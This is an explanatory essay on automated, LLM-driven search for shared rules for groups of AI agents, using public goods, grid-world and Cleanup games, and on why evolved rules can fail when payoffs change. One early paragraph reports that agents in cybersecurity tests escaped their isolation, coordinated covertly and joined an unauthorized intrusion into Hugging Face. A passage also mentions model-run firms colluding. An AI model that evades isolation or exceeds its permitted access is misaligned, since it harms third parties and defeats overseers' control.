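# Finding rules for groups of AI agents that still work when the payoffs change

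## How automated search writes rules for groups of AI agents

An AI agent is a program that observes its situation, chooses an action and carries it out. In most current systems, a large language model makes the choice. A group of agents can do badly even when each member does its own job competently. For example, two agents might fetch the same item, or all of them might wait for another to do the one task that takes effort. One remedy is to give every agent the same written rules, and researchers have begun to use software to write them. The software proposes rules, simulates a group that follows them, measures how well the group does and keeps the rules that score well. These rules can work better than the ones people write, but they can also do harm when the payoffs (what agents gain or lose from their actions) change, because the software tested them only under the old payoffs.

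In July 2026, about 1,200 AI agents were taking part in OpenAI's internal cybersecurity tests, each supposedly in isolation. They found a way to communicate, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and divided up the work. About 700 of them joined an unauthorized intrusion into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to learn how the tests worked. Törnberg (2026) concludes in *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI* that aligning individual models will not be enough, and that researchers should also study the rules that turn individual actions into collective outcomes.

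### Games, payoffs and free-riders

In game theory, a game is any situation in which each participant's gain depends on what the others do. A payoff is what an agent gains or loses from a particular combination of actions. The rule set, which several authors call a constitution, consists of the written instructions that every agent in a group receives and should follow. The designer is the person or program that searches for the rule set and imposes it, and welfare is the designer's measure of how well the whole group does. In *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory*, Novikov (2026) finds a common structure in two research traditions, one from economics and one from Soviet control theory, that at first developed without reference to each other. In both, the designer chooses the rules, the agents choose their actions, and the designer judges the rules by the outcome.

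The public goods game is the standard example of a group that needs rules. Niranjani, Kumar and Tan (2026), in *Internal vs. External*, use a version with six players. Every round each player receives 10 tokens and decides how many to pay into a common pool. The pool grows by a factor m, the multiplier, and all six players then split it equally, whoever paid. A player who pays in c tokens therefore ends the round with

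10 − c + (m/6) × (the sum of all six contributions).

With a multiplier of m = 1.5, if all six players contribute all their tokens, the pool grows from 60 to 90 and returns 15 to each player. If one player keeps their 10 tokens while the other five contribute, the pool grows from 50 to 75 and each player receives 12.5, so the player who contributed nothing ends up with 22.5. Economists call such a player a free-rider.

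Each agent is tempted to keep its tokens because a token put in the pool returns only m/6 to the agent that contributed it, here a quarter of a token, though it returns 1.5 tokens to the group. Keeping the token is better for the individual whatever the others do. If all six reason like this, nobody contributes, and each ends up with 10 tokens instead of the 15 they would get if everyone contributed fully. This conflict exists for any m between 1 and 6. Above 6, even a selfish agent would contribute, and below 1, the pool shrinks whatever goes into it, so the group does best when nobody contributes. In theory, a designer who measures welfare in total tokens and knows that m is 1.5 can simply order everyone to contribute everything, which raises welfare from 60 to 90 tokens a round.

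### Where designed rules come from

The idea of imposing rules on artificial agents is older than language models. In *On social laws for artificial agent societies*, Shoham and Tennenholtz (1995) considered robots that share a set of paths. A law such as "keep to the right" prevents head-on collisions without any negotiation and leaves each programmer free in most other respects. The alternatives, having a single programmer script every movement or having robots negotiate whenever two of them meet, work poorly with many robots and many owners. Shoham and Tennenholtz also asked whether a computer could derive such "social laws". They proved that the problem is NP-complete in general, so no known method solves every large case quickly. It is also not obvious how strict a law should be. In *Social Laws for Multi-agent Coordination in Stochastic Environments*, Fernandez, Probine and colleagues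 (2026) give the example of self-driving cars with a top speed of 10 miles per hour, which would rarely get in each other's way but would make little progress.

A second line of work, automated mechanism design, began with economic rules such as voting procedures. In *Complexity of Mechanism Design* (2002), Conitzer and Sandholm proposed that a computer calculate the best rules for each particular setting. They named as a drawback that the computer has to solve the problem anew each time. They did not object that the rules might fail on preferences outside the setting, since nobody would use them there. This is reasonable as long as the setting does not change. *A Grey-Box Approach to Automated Mechanism Design* (2010) describes an incremental variant, in which the program starts from an existing mechanism and changes parts of it step by step. The searches of 2026 follow this pattern, with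 a language model making the changes.

### Evolving a rule set in a grid world

In *Evolving Interpretable Constitutions for Multi-Agent Coordination*, Kumar, Saito and colleagues (2026) ran their search in a simulated world where six agents occupy a six-by-six grid for 40 turns. Three agents need 150 units of wood to build a shelter; the other three need 120 units of stone and 30 gems to build a market. Each agent sees only its own square and the ones around it, and takes one action per turn. It can move, gather, deposit, give something away, send a message or rest. It can also attack, which removes the victim from the game one time in four, or steal, which succeeds four times in ten. Every ten turns an "Overseer" eliminates the agent that has deposited least, so at most two reach the end. This gives each agent a motive for sabotage, because setting a rival back protects it as much as making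 progress itself.

Kumar and colleagues measure welfare with a stability score:

S = 0.5P + 0.3V − 0.2C.

P is productivity, the average progress of the two building projects. V is the share of agents alive at the end. C is the number of attacks and thefts divided by ten, capped at 1. If the sum is negative, S is zero. Since V cannot exceed one third, the highest possible score is 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.6. The weights are a value judgement, but the evolved rules beat the human-written ones under all 27 combinations of weights that Kumar and colleagues tried. In practice the survival term hardly matters, because the Overseer fixes V at one third for any group that does not kill its own members. That leaves the search to improve how fast the agents build and how little they fight.

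The search needs a starting rule set. Kumar and colleagues used a hostile one that told agents to sabotage opponents, hoard resources and put their own survival first. It scored zero. Niranjani and colleagues later ran the same kind of search from an empty rule set. Each rule has a name, some guidance in plain English and a priority number. When two rules apply, the agent should follow the higher-priority one.

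At each iteration, the program picks a stored rule set as a parent and sends it to a language model, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, with the rule set's stability score, productivity and conflict rate. It prompts the model to write a better version and suggests what to check, such as whether the rules are specific enough and whether agents waste turns. The model returns a new rule set as computer code. The program gives these rules to six simulated agents, which use the same language model, then runs two complete games and averages the two values of S.

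The program files rule sets in a table of 64 cells according to how many rules they contain and how well they score. A new rule set enters the table only if its cell is empty or it scores higher than the one already there, so the table can keep both short and long rule sets. When the program picks parents, it draws 30 percent of them from the elite, 60 percent with a preference for high scores and 10 percent at random. It also maintains three separate populations, called islands, of ten rule sets each. Every five iterations, the best two on each island migrate to the next, which spreads good rules without necessarily spreading one island's flaws to the others. After 30 iterations, the program returns the best rule set it has found.

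It is plausible that searching with three islands works better than searching with one, but five runs are too few to settle it. Three runs with a single island reached 0.364, 0.536 and 0.255, while two runs with three islands reached 0.577 and 0.530, so the best single-island run beat the weaker three-island run. In the worst single-island run, the search got stuck on rules under which agents sent messages nearly all the time.

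In the winning run, the first edit removed the fighting and brought S to 0.104. By iteration 18, S had reached 0.517 with a rule that sent agents towards whatever resource their team lacked most. Iteration 23 introduced a rule named "Deposit First", and S rose to 0.577. The rule begins, "If carrying any resource your team needs, use DEPOSIT_RESOURCES immediately." Another of the seven evolved rules reads, "Do NOT use ATTACK or STEAL unless directly attacked in the same turn."

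Over ten runs, the evolved rule set averaged S = 0.556. Rules that Claude Opus 4.5 wrote in a single attempt averaged 0.332, also over ten runs, and a human-designed rule set that asked agents to be helpful, harmless and honest averaged 0.249. Nearly all of the difference lies in productivity, which was 91 percent under the evolved rules, 51 percent under Claude's and 30 percent under the human-designed ones. Agents spent 62.2 percent of their actions on messages and gifts under the human-designed rules, compared with 0.9 percent under the evolved rules. For example, one agent carrying wood used its turn to announce that it was on its way to deposit it. Kumar and colleagues explain that agents with the same concrete rules can predict one another and have little need to talk.

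The comparison with the one-shot rules somewhat favors the search. Kumar and colleagues describe Claude as having full knowledge of the objective, but the prompt they print describes the game without giving the formula for S and includes a statement that there is no explicit winner. The evolutionary search received the score after every attempt and used about 180 simulations. There is also a small selection effect, because keeping the highest of many noisy scores tends to overestimate the winner. The winning rule set scored 0.577 when the program picked it and 0.556 over ten runs, including the two used to select it.

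Several of the evolved rules make sense only in this world. One has the market team look for stone first and gems second. Another mentions the Overseer's ten-turn cycle, and the rule against attacks ends with a reminder that avoiding conflict protects the score. Kumar and colleagues leave it to future work to find out whether evolved rules transfer to other environments.

### A search that redesigns the search

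Someone has to choose the prompt, the feedback and the number of rounds in such a search. *Discovering Cooperative Pipelines* (Gallego, 2026) automates these choices too. Its rule set is a single Python function that every agent executes, so no agent can disobey. The function takes the agent's number as an input, so it can send one agent to clean while another picks fruit.

The search has two levels. On the inner level, a language model writes the function, a simulator runs it, and the model revises it based on the results, usually over two or three rounds. On the outer level, a coding agent, Claude Opus 4.6, edits the language model's prompt, the feedback it gets, the library of ready-made functions it can call and the number of rounds. After each edit, the inner level runs again. The coding agent keeps the edit if the new function beats the best score so far, and otherwise undoes it. It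 cannot alter the simulator, the scoring or the language model's weights. In 12 runs, the coding agent went through 100 iterations, keeping 47 edits and undoing 46. The remaining iterations were baseline measurements.

Gallego used two games, each 1,000 steps long. Cleanup is a public goods game played out over space and time, in which ten agents share a river and an orchard. Each apple gives an agent a reward of 1, but apples regrow only while the river is clean enough. Each act of cleaning benefits everybody but reduces the cleaner's reward by 1. In Gathering, four agents share apples that regrow on a timer, and each is tempted to drive the others away. In both games, agents can fire a beam that takes a rival out of play for a while.

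Gallego also used two measures of welfare. Efficiency is the total reward of all agents per time step, and "maximin" is the total reward of the worst-off agent. The baselines were a hand-designed pipeline from Gallego's earlier work and GEPA, an automated method that rewrites only the prompt, run with a similar number of evaluations. The table gives average scores.

| Game and goal | Model writing the program | Hand-designed | GEPA | Two-level search |
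|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cleanup, efficiency | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.93 | 1.34 | 3.20 |
| Cleanup, efficiency | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.86 | 1.04 | 3.12 |
| Cleanup, worst-off agent | Gemini 3.1 Pro | −159 | 143 | 290 |
| Cleanup, worst-off agent | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −151 | −147 | 179 |
| Gathering, efficiency | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.04 | 2.08 | 2.49 |
| Gathering, efficiency | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.03 | 1.20 | 2.52 |

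The two-level search does best in every row, though each of its averages comes from only two runs. The choice of welfare measure also changed the kind of rule the search produced. When the goal in Cleanup was efficiency, the programs made some agents permanent cleaners, and the worst-off agent lost about 200 points over the game. When the goal was the worst-off agent's welfare, all four runs produced a way to share the cleaning. In three runs the agents took turns, and in the fourth they all switched together between cleaning and picking, depending on how dirty the river was. Pursuing fairness lowered efficiency only slightly with Gemini, from 3.20 to 3.16, but more with Sonnet, from 3.12 to 2.57. In Gathering, where every agent faces the same temptation, the programs written for efficiency already gave agents nearly equal outcomes and needed no rule for sharing work.

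Gallego scores programs on "held-out seeds", which change the random events in the game but not the payoffs. This is a much weaker test than a held-out game with payoffs that weren't used in the search. The outer level also uses these scores to decide which edits to keep. Even with constant payoffs, chance changed the results a great deal. In one of the maximin runs, an identical configuration could score 295 on one set of seeds and 100 on another. The coding agent responded by using more seeds per evaluation. It also added advice to the prompt, such as using two or three cleaners at a time on shifts of about 50 steps. This advice fits the game as it stood, with its particular rate of pollution and cost of cleaning.

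### One fixed game, and what can differ from it

Both searches solve the same mathematical problem. Write W(r, g) for the average welfare of a group that follows rule set r in game g, and g₀ for the game in the simulator. The search looks for

r* = the rule set r that makes W(r, g₀) as large as possible.

Nobody can compute W exactly, so the program estimates it from a small number of simulated games. For Kumar and colleagues, W is the expected stability score, estimated from two games per candidate during the search. For Gallego, r is the shared program and W is either efficiency or the return of the worst-off agent, estimated from 5 to 12 seeds. In both cases the program averages over chance variation within the game, such as where the resources lie or how a language model answers. The game g₀ stays fixed, so W(r, g) for any other g doesn't enter the calculation. The search therefore can't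 distinguish two rule sets that do equally well in g₀, even if one of them would be ruinous in a neighbouring game. The result is usually called overfitting, meaning that a rule set scores well in the games used in the search and badly in others.

In the simplest payoff shift, the game in use has the same players, actions and rules of play as g₀, but the payoffs differ in size. In the public goods game, for example, if everyone follows the rule "Contribute 10 tokens each round", each player ends up with 10m tokens. That is 15 tokens at m = 1.5 but 7.5 at m = 0.75, which is less than the 10 each would keep if nobody contributed. Niranjani and colleagues gave their search a value of 1.5 for m. The rule set it found was the best of those from three methods at that value, but the worst when they lowered m to 0.75.

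Switching to a different kind of game is a larger change. Taking turns at cleaning solves a problem that arises in Cleanup but not in Gathering. Niranjani and colleagues also tested a trading game in which agents with private stocks and goals barter in pairs. In that game, neither evolved rules nor rules that the agents voted on made a significant difference compared with no rules. The researchers argue that a good offer depends on what the other party wants, which no fixed instruction can anticipate.

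The agents may also differ, even if every payoff stays the same. *Mechanisms for Automated Negotiation in State Oriented Domains* objected in the 1990s that social laws assume designers control the agents completely, when an agent might do better by breaking a law that all the others obey. Recent work with language models supports the objection. In *Institutional AI*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) had models run firms in a simulated market and found that a written ban on collusion produced no reliable improvement. Enforced penalties cut severe collusion from 50 percent of runs to 5.6 percent.

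Language-model agents can also respond to a rule in the opposite way from people, so a rule that works for people may not work for them. Many versions of the public goods game let players pay to punish one another. In the human experiment that *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) uses as its benchmark, this option raised contributions in the final round by about twelve tokens. Among language-model agents, it lowered contributions slightly, by between 0.25 and 2.32 tokens depending on the size of the model.

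Finally, the other agents may be hostile. In the original grid world, all six agents ran on one model and shared one rule set. In *Constitutional Arms Races in the Public Goods Game*, Kumar, Singh and colleagues (2026) acknowledge that those experiments tested only one environment and included no adaptive opponent. They then evolve separate rule sets for two factions with opposed aims.

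## An evolved rule set tested under changed payoffs

A payoff shift is the easiest of these changes to study on its own, because a researcher can alter one number and leave the rest of the game alone. Niranjani and colleagues did this with the public goods game. Their main question was whether a group of agents does better with rules it makes itself or with rules found by an evolutionary search. The evolved rules came last at the lowest multiplier, but it is hard to tell from the published scores how much they lost there, because the welfare measure changes with the payoffs.

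### Three games and three sources of rules

The experiment used the grid world, the public goods game and the trading game, each with six agents. In all three, an Overseer eliminates the weakest agent every ten turns. In the public goods game, which lasts 40 rounds, the weakest agent is the one with the least accumulated wealth. The agents still in play share the pool. Players can also spend tokens to punish a player of their choice. Each token spent takes three from that player, so the group loses four. The grid world ran for 80 turns instead of the original 40, and no agent survived to the end.

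Every agent ran on GPT-OSS-120B. In the first condition, the agents received a description of the game and no rules. In the second, which Niranjani and colleagues call deliberation, the group started with an empty rule set and could amend it every ten turns. Each agent saw the current rules and a summary of how the group was doing, and could propose up to two amendments that added, changed or repealed a rule. The agents voted on the amendments without debate, and an amendment passed if it got more votes for than against. In the third condition, the agents followed a finished rule set that they could not change. It came from the same kind of search that Kumar and colleagues used, except that the program judged each candidate on one simulated game instead of two.

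Each condition played each game ten times, which makes 90 runs. The test of changed payoffs added another 90, with ten runs for each condition at each of three multipliers. The first 90 runs gave these average stability scores:

| Game | No rules | Voted rules | Evolved rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid world | 0.257 | 0.319 | 0.458 |
| Public goods, m = 1.5 | 0.336 | 0.376 | 0.472 |
| Trading | 0.429 | 0.420 | 0.438 |

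The evolved rules clearly beat the voted ones in the grid world and the public goods game. The voted rules did better than no rules in the public goods game, but their advantage in the grid world could be chance (p = 0.18). In trading, no difference is statistically significant. The trading score is also a questionable measure of welfare, because it counts every rejected offer as conflict, so an agent that turns down a bad deal lowers the group's score.

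### What the search wrote and what the agents voted for

The evolved rule set for the public goods game has three rules. The highest-priority rule reads, "Each round, contribute the maximum allowed amount: contribute(10)." Another requires agents to spend one token punishing any player who contributed less than 10 in the previous round. This rule is slightly muddled because it also limits each agent to one punishment token a round, which isn't enough to punish two free-riders. The last rule requires every agent to announce each round that it will contribute 10.

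Much of this was already in the search's prompts. One stated that the multiplier was 1.5 and that full contribution is best for the group, and it listed punishment among the available actions. Another had a language model rate candidate rules partly on whether they resisted free-riding and used punishment strategically. In effect, the search turned the right answer for one multiplier into an order that omitted the condition under which it was right.

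The deliberating groups wrote longer and more bureaucratic rules. In the public goods group with the best score, the agents voted that everyone must contribute between 1 and 10 percent of their wealth each round. They also set up a fund to redistribute wealth when inequality was high, and emergency relief for players who fell far behind. Under the contribution rule, shortfalls and excesses would be "automatically adjusted", but the simulation had no mechanism for doing this. Agents read the rule and decided what to do. Of the 30 deliberating groups across the three games, 29 adopted an administrative penalty of this kind and 27 adopted a minimum standard of contribution or performance. None proposed costly punishment by peers, in which an agent gives up some of its own payoff to reduce another's.

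Niranjani and colleagues suggest that a self-governing group is reluctant to impose sanctions on its own members, whereas an outside designer is not. Human groups are reluctant too, but most overcome it. In *Who to punish?* (2009), Ertan, Page and Putterman let groups of students vote on whether members could punish one another in a public goods game. In 160 group votes, no group allowed members to punish high contributors. Most groups were also unwilling at first to allow punishment of low contributors, but support grew with experience, and the groups that allowed only this kind of punishment cooperated unusually well. An earlier version of the study, *Can Endogenously Chosen Institutions Mitigate the Free-Rider Problem and Reduce Perverse Punishment?* (2005), reports that a minority of groups never allowed any punishment.

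The students had an easier task than the agents, though. Their ballot listed punishing low contributors as an option, and before each vote after the first they saw other groups' rules and earnings. The agents had to think of punishment themselves and saw only their own group's results. Giving the agents the same ballot would be a simple way to find out whether they object to punishment or just don't think of it.

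A third possibility is that language models lean away from punishment in general. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) let seven agents reward as well as punish each other. Human players in a similar experiment punished 1.66 times for every reward, while the ratio for the models ranged from 0 to 0.88. Such a tendency can't be the whole explanation here, because the same model, GPT-OSS-120B, wrote the evolved punishment rule, though only the search's prompts drew its attention to free-riding. Niranjani and colleagues also overstate their result when they write that evolution "reliably discovers" punishment. They print one evolved rule set per game, and only the one for public goods tells agents to punish.

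### Lowering the multiplier

For the payoff test, the researchers kept the evolved rules exactly as they were and ran all three conditions at m = 1.5, 1.0 and 0.75. The average stability scores were:

| Multiplier | No rules | Voted rules | Evolved rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.332 | 0.380 | 0.470 |
| 1.0 | 0.422 | 0.465 | 0.475 |
| 0.75 | 0.513 | 0.536 | 0.477 |

The individual scores in the paper's appendix average to exactly these nine figures. The runs at m = 1.5 are new, and their averages are close to those of the first comparison. Single runs are less repeatable. With the same random seed, a group without rules scored 0.334 in the first comparison and 0.423 in the second, because the seed does not fully determine the language model's answers.

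At m = 0.75 the ranking reversed. The evolved rules did worse than the voted rules on all ten seeds and worse than no rules on nine. The gap between voted and evolved rules is far too large to be chance. The gap between evolved rules and no rules (p = 0.003) narrowly misses the significance threshold of 0.0028, which is corrected for 18 comparisons, and the small lead of voted rules over no rules (p = 0.037) misses it by much more. But the harm from the evolved rules hardly needs a statistical test, because a multiplier below 1 shrinks the pool.

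Strangely, no column in the table goes down, even though the game becomes less generous from one row to the next. The groups without rules and the groups with voted rules seem to do much better, and the groups with evolved rules seem to do slightly better.

### Why the score hides the loss

This happens because of how the score measures productivity. Kumar and colleagues included productivity to capture the society's total output, and in the grid world they could measure it against two fixed building targets. The public goods game has no such target, so Niranjani and colleagues divide the agents' average wealth by what one agent would earn by surviving all 40 rounds in a group that always contributes everything, which is 10m tokens a round, or 400m in total. This divisor falls with the multiplier, from 600 tokens at m = 1.5 to 400 at m = 1.0 and 300 at m = 0.75.

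The average agent does not survive all 40 rounds. The Overseer eliminates one agent after round 10 and others after rounds 20, 30 and 40, and the remaining two reach the end. The average lifetime is

(10 + 20 + 30 + 40 + 40 + 40) / 6 = 30 rounds.

In a group that always contributes everything, the average agent thus collects 30 × 10m = 300m tokens, and productivity is

P = 300m / 400m = 0.75.

With one third of the agents surviving and no punishment, the multiplier cancels out of the stability score, which is 0.5 × 0.75 + 0.3 × 1/3 = 0.475. The evolved rules scored within 0.005 of this in all three rows because the agents obeyed them.

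Multiplying productivity by the yardstick gives the average number of tokens per agent:

| Multiplier | No rules | Voted rules | Evolved rules | If nobody contributes or punishes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 284 | 338 | 444 | 300 |
| 1.0 | 261 | 292 | 300 | 300 |
| 0.75 | 251 | 263 | 226 | 300 |

Agents in every condition have fewer tokens as the multiplier falls. Under the evolved rules, their wealth fell by about half between m = 1.5 and m = 0.75, while their score rose slightly from 0.470 to 0.477, so anyone monitoring only the score would have missed the loss.

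The yardstick also depends on full contribution being the best a group can do, which is true only when m is above 1. At m = 0.75, agents who keep all their tokens and never punish earn 300 each, for a score of 0.6. No condition scored close to that. A rule to contribute only when m is above 1 would have matched it if the agents had also refrained from punishing, but the study did not include such a rule.

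### Punishment that the paper does not report

At m = 1.0 the pool pays out exactly what goes in, so contributions can move tokens between agents but can't change the group's total. Every group should therefore average 300 tokens per agent. Groups with the evolved rules did, but those with voted rules averaged 292 and those without rules averaged 261, so something other than contributions must have destroyed tokens in those groups.

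Punishment is the obvious candidate, but Niranjani and colleagues report zero conflict in all 90 runs of the multiplier test, and conflict in this game means the number of tokens spent on punishment as a share of the total budget. Their own scores contradict this. In the first run without rules at m = 1.0, productivity was 0.643. With zero conflict, the score would be

0.5 × 0.643 + 0.1 = 0.4215.

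The reported score is 0.416. The difference of 0.0055 is the conflict penalty, 0.2C, so C is 0.0275. If the budget is ten tokens for each of six agents over 40 rounds, or 2,400 tokens, the group spent about 66 tokens on punishment.

The missing wealth gives a second estimate. A productivity of 0.643 corresponds to 257 tokens per agent, 43 short of 300, which makes about 257 missing tokens for the whole group. Each token spent on punishment costs the group four, so it would take about 64 of them to produce this shortfall. The two estimates agree to within rounding, and they do so in all 20 runs at m = 1.0 with voted rules or no rules. The difference between the conditions at this multiplier comes entirely from punishment. (The report of zero conflict in the trading game is also wrong, and by more.)

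The same method shows roughly how much the agents contributed at the other two multipliers. All the agents together receive 1,800 tokens over their lifetimes, so

group wealth = 1,800 + (m − 1) × tokens contributed − 4 × tokens spent on punishment.

The gap in the score gives the amount of punishment, and the equation then gives the contributions. At m = 1.0 the contributions drop out of the equation, so they can't be recovered from it.

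| Rules | Punishment tokens per game at m = 1.5 / 1.0 / 0.75 | Share of tokens contributed at m = 1.5 / 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55 / 58 / 72 | 14% / 1% |
| Voted | 20 / 11 / 16 | 34% / 35% |
| Evolved | 3 / 0 / 1 | 97% / 97% |

These figures are approximate because the published scores have only three decimals. The deliberating groups contributed about a third of their tokens both when contributing was useful and when it was wasteful. That is hard to reconcile with Niranjani and colleagues' conclusion that deliberation gives up some peak performance in exchange for "structural responsiveness", meaning that the group can adjust to the incentives it faces. The agents without rules did cut their contributions, from a low level to almost nothing. They still ended up slightly poorer than the deliberating groups at m = 0.75, because they lost about 48 tokens each to punishment, against 11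 in the deliberating groups.

So the voted rules came first at m = 0.75 because the groups that voted wasted fewer tokens on contributions than those under the evolved rules, and fewer on punishment than those without rules. Some of them may have adapted, since individual groups at m = 0.75 contributed anything from about a sixth to about two thirds of their tokens, but on average there is no sign of it. One reason may be that deliberating groups tend to set minimum contributions. Seven of the ten public goods groups in the first comparison adopted one, and at m = 0.75 any such minimum wastes tokens.

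The only groups with a rule to punish free-riders hardly punished anyone, because nearly every agent contributed 10. The researchers did not test the rule set without the punishment rule, so it is unclear whether the threat of punishment made agents contribute or the order to contribute would have been enough by itself.

The agents without rules may have punished for a different reason. The Overseer eliminates the poorest player, so an agent that spends one token to take three from a rival gains two tokens on that rival and may outlive it. The threat of elimination also discourages contributions at any multiplier, because everyone receives the same share of the pool and a player who contributes 10 tokens always falls 10 behind one who contributes nothing. The published scores do not show who punished whom. In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, which has no Overseer,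 agents at three of the six model sizes punished high contributors more than low ones, but the pattern was unstable and reversed in the largest model.

People can also get stuck with a harmful rule of this kind. In *Peer punishment promotes enforcement of bad social norms* (Abbink, Gangadharan and colleagues, 2017), groups of four played a public goods game with the equivalent of m = 0.8, so every contribution shrank the group's wealth. Players contributed 0.7 units a round on average when they could not punish each other and 3.4 when they could. In a follow-up experiment, more than half of the participants rated contributing nothing as very inappropriate, even though it was best for the group. Without punishment, the human norm largely faded, as contributions started high and then declined. The agents under the evolved rules kept contributing nearly everything with almost no punishment.

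### How far the result reaches

All the agents ran on one model, so the size of the effect could be quite different with another. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues found that groups of o1-mini, a model trained to reason at length before answering, contributed 5.4 of their 20 tokens on average, while groups of Llama-3.3-70B contributed 18.7. GPT-OSS-120B is also a reasoning model, and it contributed little without rules. Agents that already contribute nearly everything would gain less from the evolved rules at m = 1.5. If they still contributed nearly everything at m = 0.75, they would do about as badly without rules as with the evolved ones.

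The researchers varied only the multiplier, kept groups at six, and tested just one value below 1, so the point at which the evolved rules start to do harm is uncertain. Linear interpolation between the token averages at m = 1.0 and m = 0.75 suggests that the evolved rules fall behind the voted rules at about m = 0.96 and behind no rules at about m = 0.85. They still come out ahead slightly below 1 because of the punishment in the other groups, and with less punishment they would fall behind at a value closer to 1. The multiplier also stayed the same throughout each game, so a deliberating group never had to notice a change and repeal a rule that had worked until then.

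The paper reports only one evolved rule set for each game. Ten runs with the same rules show how much results vary by chance during play, but not how much they would vary between searches. Niranjani and colleagues reported the rule set with the highest average on the same ten seeds used for the comparison, which favors evolution a little at m = 1.5. A different search might have produced a rule set that did as well at m = 1.5 and caused less harm at m = 0.75. The paper also describes a "Universal" search that scores every candidate in all three games, but gives no results for it.

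## Four criteria for choosing a rule when payoffs are uncertain

The search that produced the rule "contribute 10" used a single multiplier, 1.5. A designer who knows only that the multiplier will lie between 0.75 and 1.5 has to compare rules that do well at one end of this range and badly at the other. Decision theorists have proposed several criteria for such comparisons. In the public goods game, these criteria lead to different rules, ranging from full contribution to none.

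### One rule under four criteria

Take the rule "contribute x tokens each round", where x can be anything from 0 to 10, and suppose that all agents obey it and nobody punishes anyone. Each agent keeps 10 − x tokens and gets mx back from the pool, so welfare per agent per round is

W = 10 − x + mx = 10 + (m − 1)x.

Each contributed token raises the group's wealth by half a token when m = 1.5 and lowers it by a quarter of a token when m = 0.75.

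One criterion is the highest average welfare. If all multipliers in the range are equally likely, their mean is 1.125 and average welfare is 10 + 0.125x, which is highest at x = 10, where it equals 11.25 tokens. Searching at m = 1.5 alone leads to the same rule. Any distribution of multipliers with a mean above 1 also selects this rule, however much the agents lose when m is low.

A designer who cares only about the worst case would instead choose x = 0, which guarantees 10 tokens. For any x above 0, welfare is lowest at m = 0.75, where it is 10 − 0.25x.

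Distributionally robust optimization (DRO) lies between the two. The designer has a best guess about the probabilities but does not fully trust it, and so draws up an ambiguity set, the collection of probability distributions that seem plausible. The designer then picks the rule whose average is best under the least favourable distribution in the set. Suppose the best guess is that m is either 0.75 or 1.5, at even odds, and that the probability of 0.75 could be off by as much as d. The least favourable distribution gives 0.75 a probability of 1/2 + d, and average welfare is then

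10 + (0.125 − 0.75d)x.

The bracket is positive when d is below 1/6, so the best choice is x = 10 below that threshold and x = 0 above it. A small change in how much the designer trusts the guess can therefore switch the rule from one extreme to the other.

Minimax regret gives something in the middle. Regret is the welfare of the best available rule in a given game minus the welfare of the rule in use. The best rule is x = 10 when m is above 1 and x = 0 when m is below 1, so regret is 0.5(10 − x) at m = 1.5 and 0.25x at m = 0.75. It is smaller everywhere in between. Raising x lowers the regret at the top of the range and increases it at the bottom, so the largest regret is as small as possible when the two are equal:

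0.5(10 − x) = 0.25x, which gives x = 6.67.

The largest regret is then 1.67 tokens. If agents can contribute only whole tokens, the best choice is 7, with a largest regret of 1.75.

| Rule | Welfare at m = 1.5 | Welfare at m = 0.75 | Regret at m = 1.5 | Regret at m = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contribute 10 | 15 | 7.5 | 0 | 2.5 |
| Contribute 6.67 | 13.33 | 8.33 | 1.67 | 1.67 |
| Contribute 0 | 10 | 10 | 5 | 0 |
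| Contribute 10 if m exceeds 1, otherwise 0 | 15 | 10 | 0 | 0 |

The conditional rule in the last row has no regret at any multiplier. It never does worse than a fixed amount and sometimes does better. Manski (2026) writes in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* that there is a consensus among decision theorists that nobody should choose an option when another is better in this sense. A designer therefore needs the four criteria only when the agents can't tell what m is, or find out too late. Niranjani and colleagues write that their agents could observe the multiplier, so a conditional rule was feasible in their game.

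### The general formulas

As before, W(r, g) is the average welfare of a group that follows rule set r in game g. G is the set of games the designer considers possible, P is a probability distribution over G, A is the ambiguity set, and E_P is the average under P.

| Criterion | The designer chooses the r that |
|---|---|
| Highest average | maximizes E_P[W(r, g)] for one chosen P |
| Worst case | maximizes the minimum of W(r, g) over all g in G |
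| DRO | maximizes the minimum of E_P[W(r, g)] over all P in A |
| Minimax regret | minimizes the maximum over all g in G of [max over r′ of W(r′, g)] − W(r, g) |

If A contains a single distribution, DRO reduces to the highest average. If A contains every distribution over G, DRO reduces to the worst case, because one of those distributions puts all the probability on the worst game. The idea predates the name DRO. Manski (2019), in *Econometrics For Decision Making*, notes that statisticians call it Γ-maximin and economic theorists call it maxmin expected utility. He also describes a hybrid that minimizes the largest average regret over the set of distributions. In the contribution example, the hybrid also stays at x = 10 until d reaches 1/6, but then drops to 6.67 instead of 0.

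Three of these criteria also appear in machine-learning research. In *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020) point out that domain randomization, or training on games drawn at random from a chosen range, amounts to Laplace's principle of treating unknown possibilities as equally likely. Training against an adversary that picks the hardest game corresponds to the statistician Abraham Wald's worst-case criterion. The researchers' own method approximates minimax regret, which they credit to the statistician Leonard Savage.

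Only minimax regret gave an intermediate contribution, and this has to do with the straight lines in the example. Average welfare changes by the same amount with each extra token, so if one token is worth contributing, all ten are. The same goes for welfare in the worst case. The largest regret, by contrast, follows one line that falls with x and then another that rises, and its minimum is where they cross. Manski finds the same pattern when a health planner must divide patients between two treatments with uncertain effects. The worst-case criterion gives everyone the same treatment, while minimax regret splits the patients. His formula for the split also fits the public goods game. Keeping a token is worth exactly 1 to the group and contributing it is worth between 0.75 and 1.5, so the share to contribute is

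(1.5 − 1) / [(1.5 − 1) + (1 − 0.75)] = 2/3,

or 6.67 tokens out of 10. Manski's argument for splitting is that it limits the damage from both possible mistakes, where a uniform choice rules out one mistake and leaves the other at full size.

### Where the odds come from

The case for averaging is strong if the designer has good reason to trust the probabilities. Savage showed in 1954 that people whose choices obey a few plausible axioms act as if they were maximizing an expected value. *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty* (2022) cites this result against the alternatives. But the axioms don't determine what the probabilities should be, and a designer with no evidence about future payoffs may resort to treating them as equally likely.

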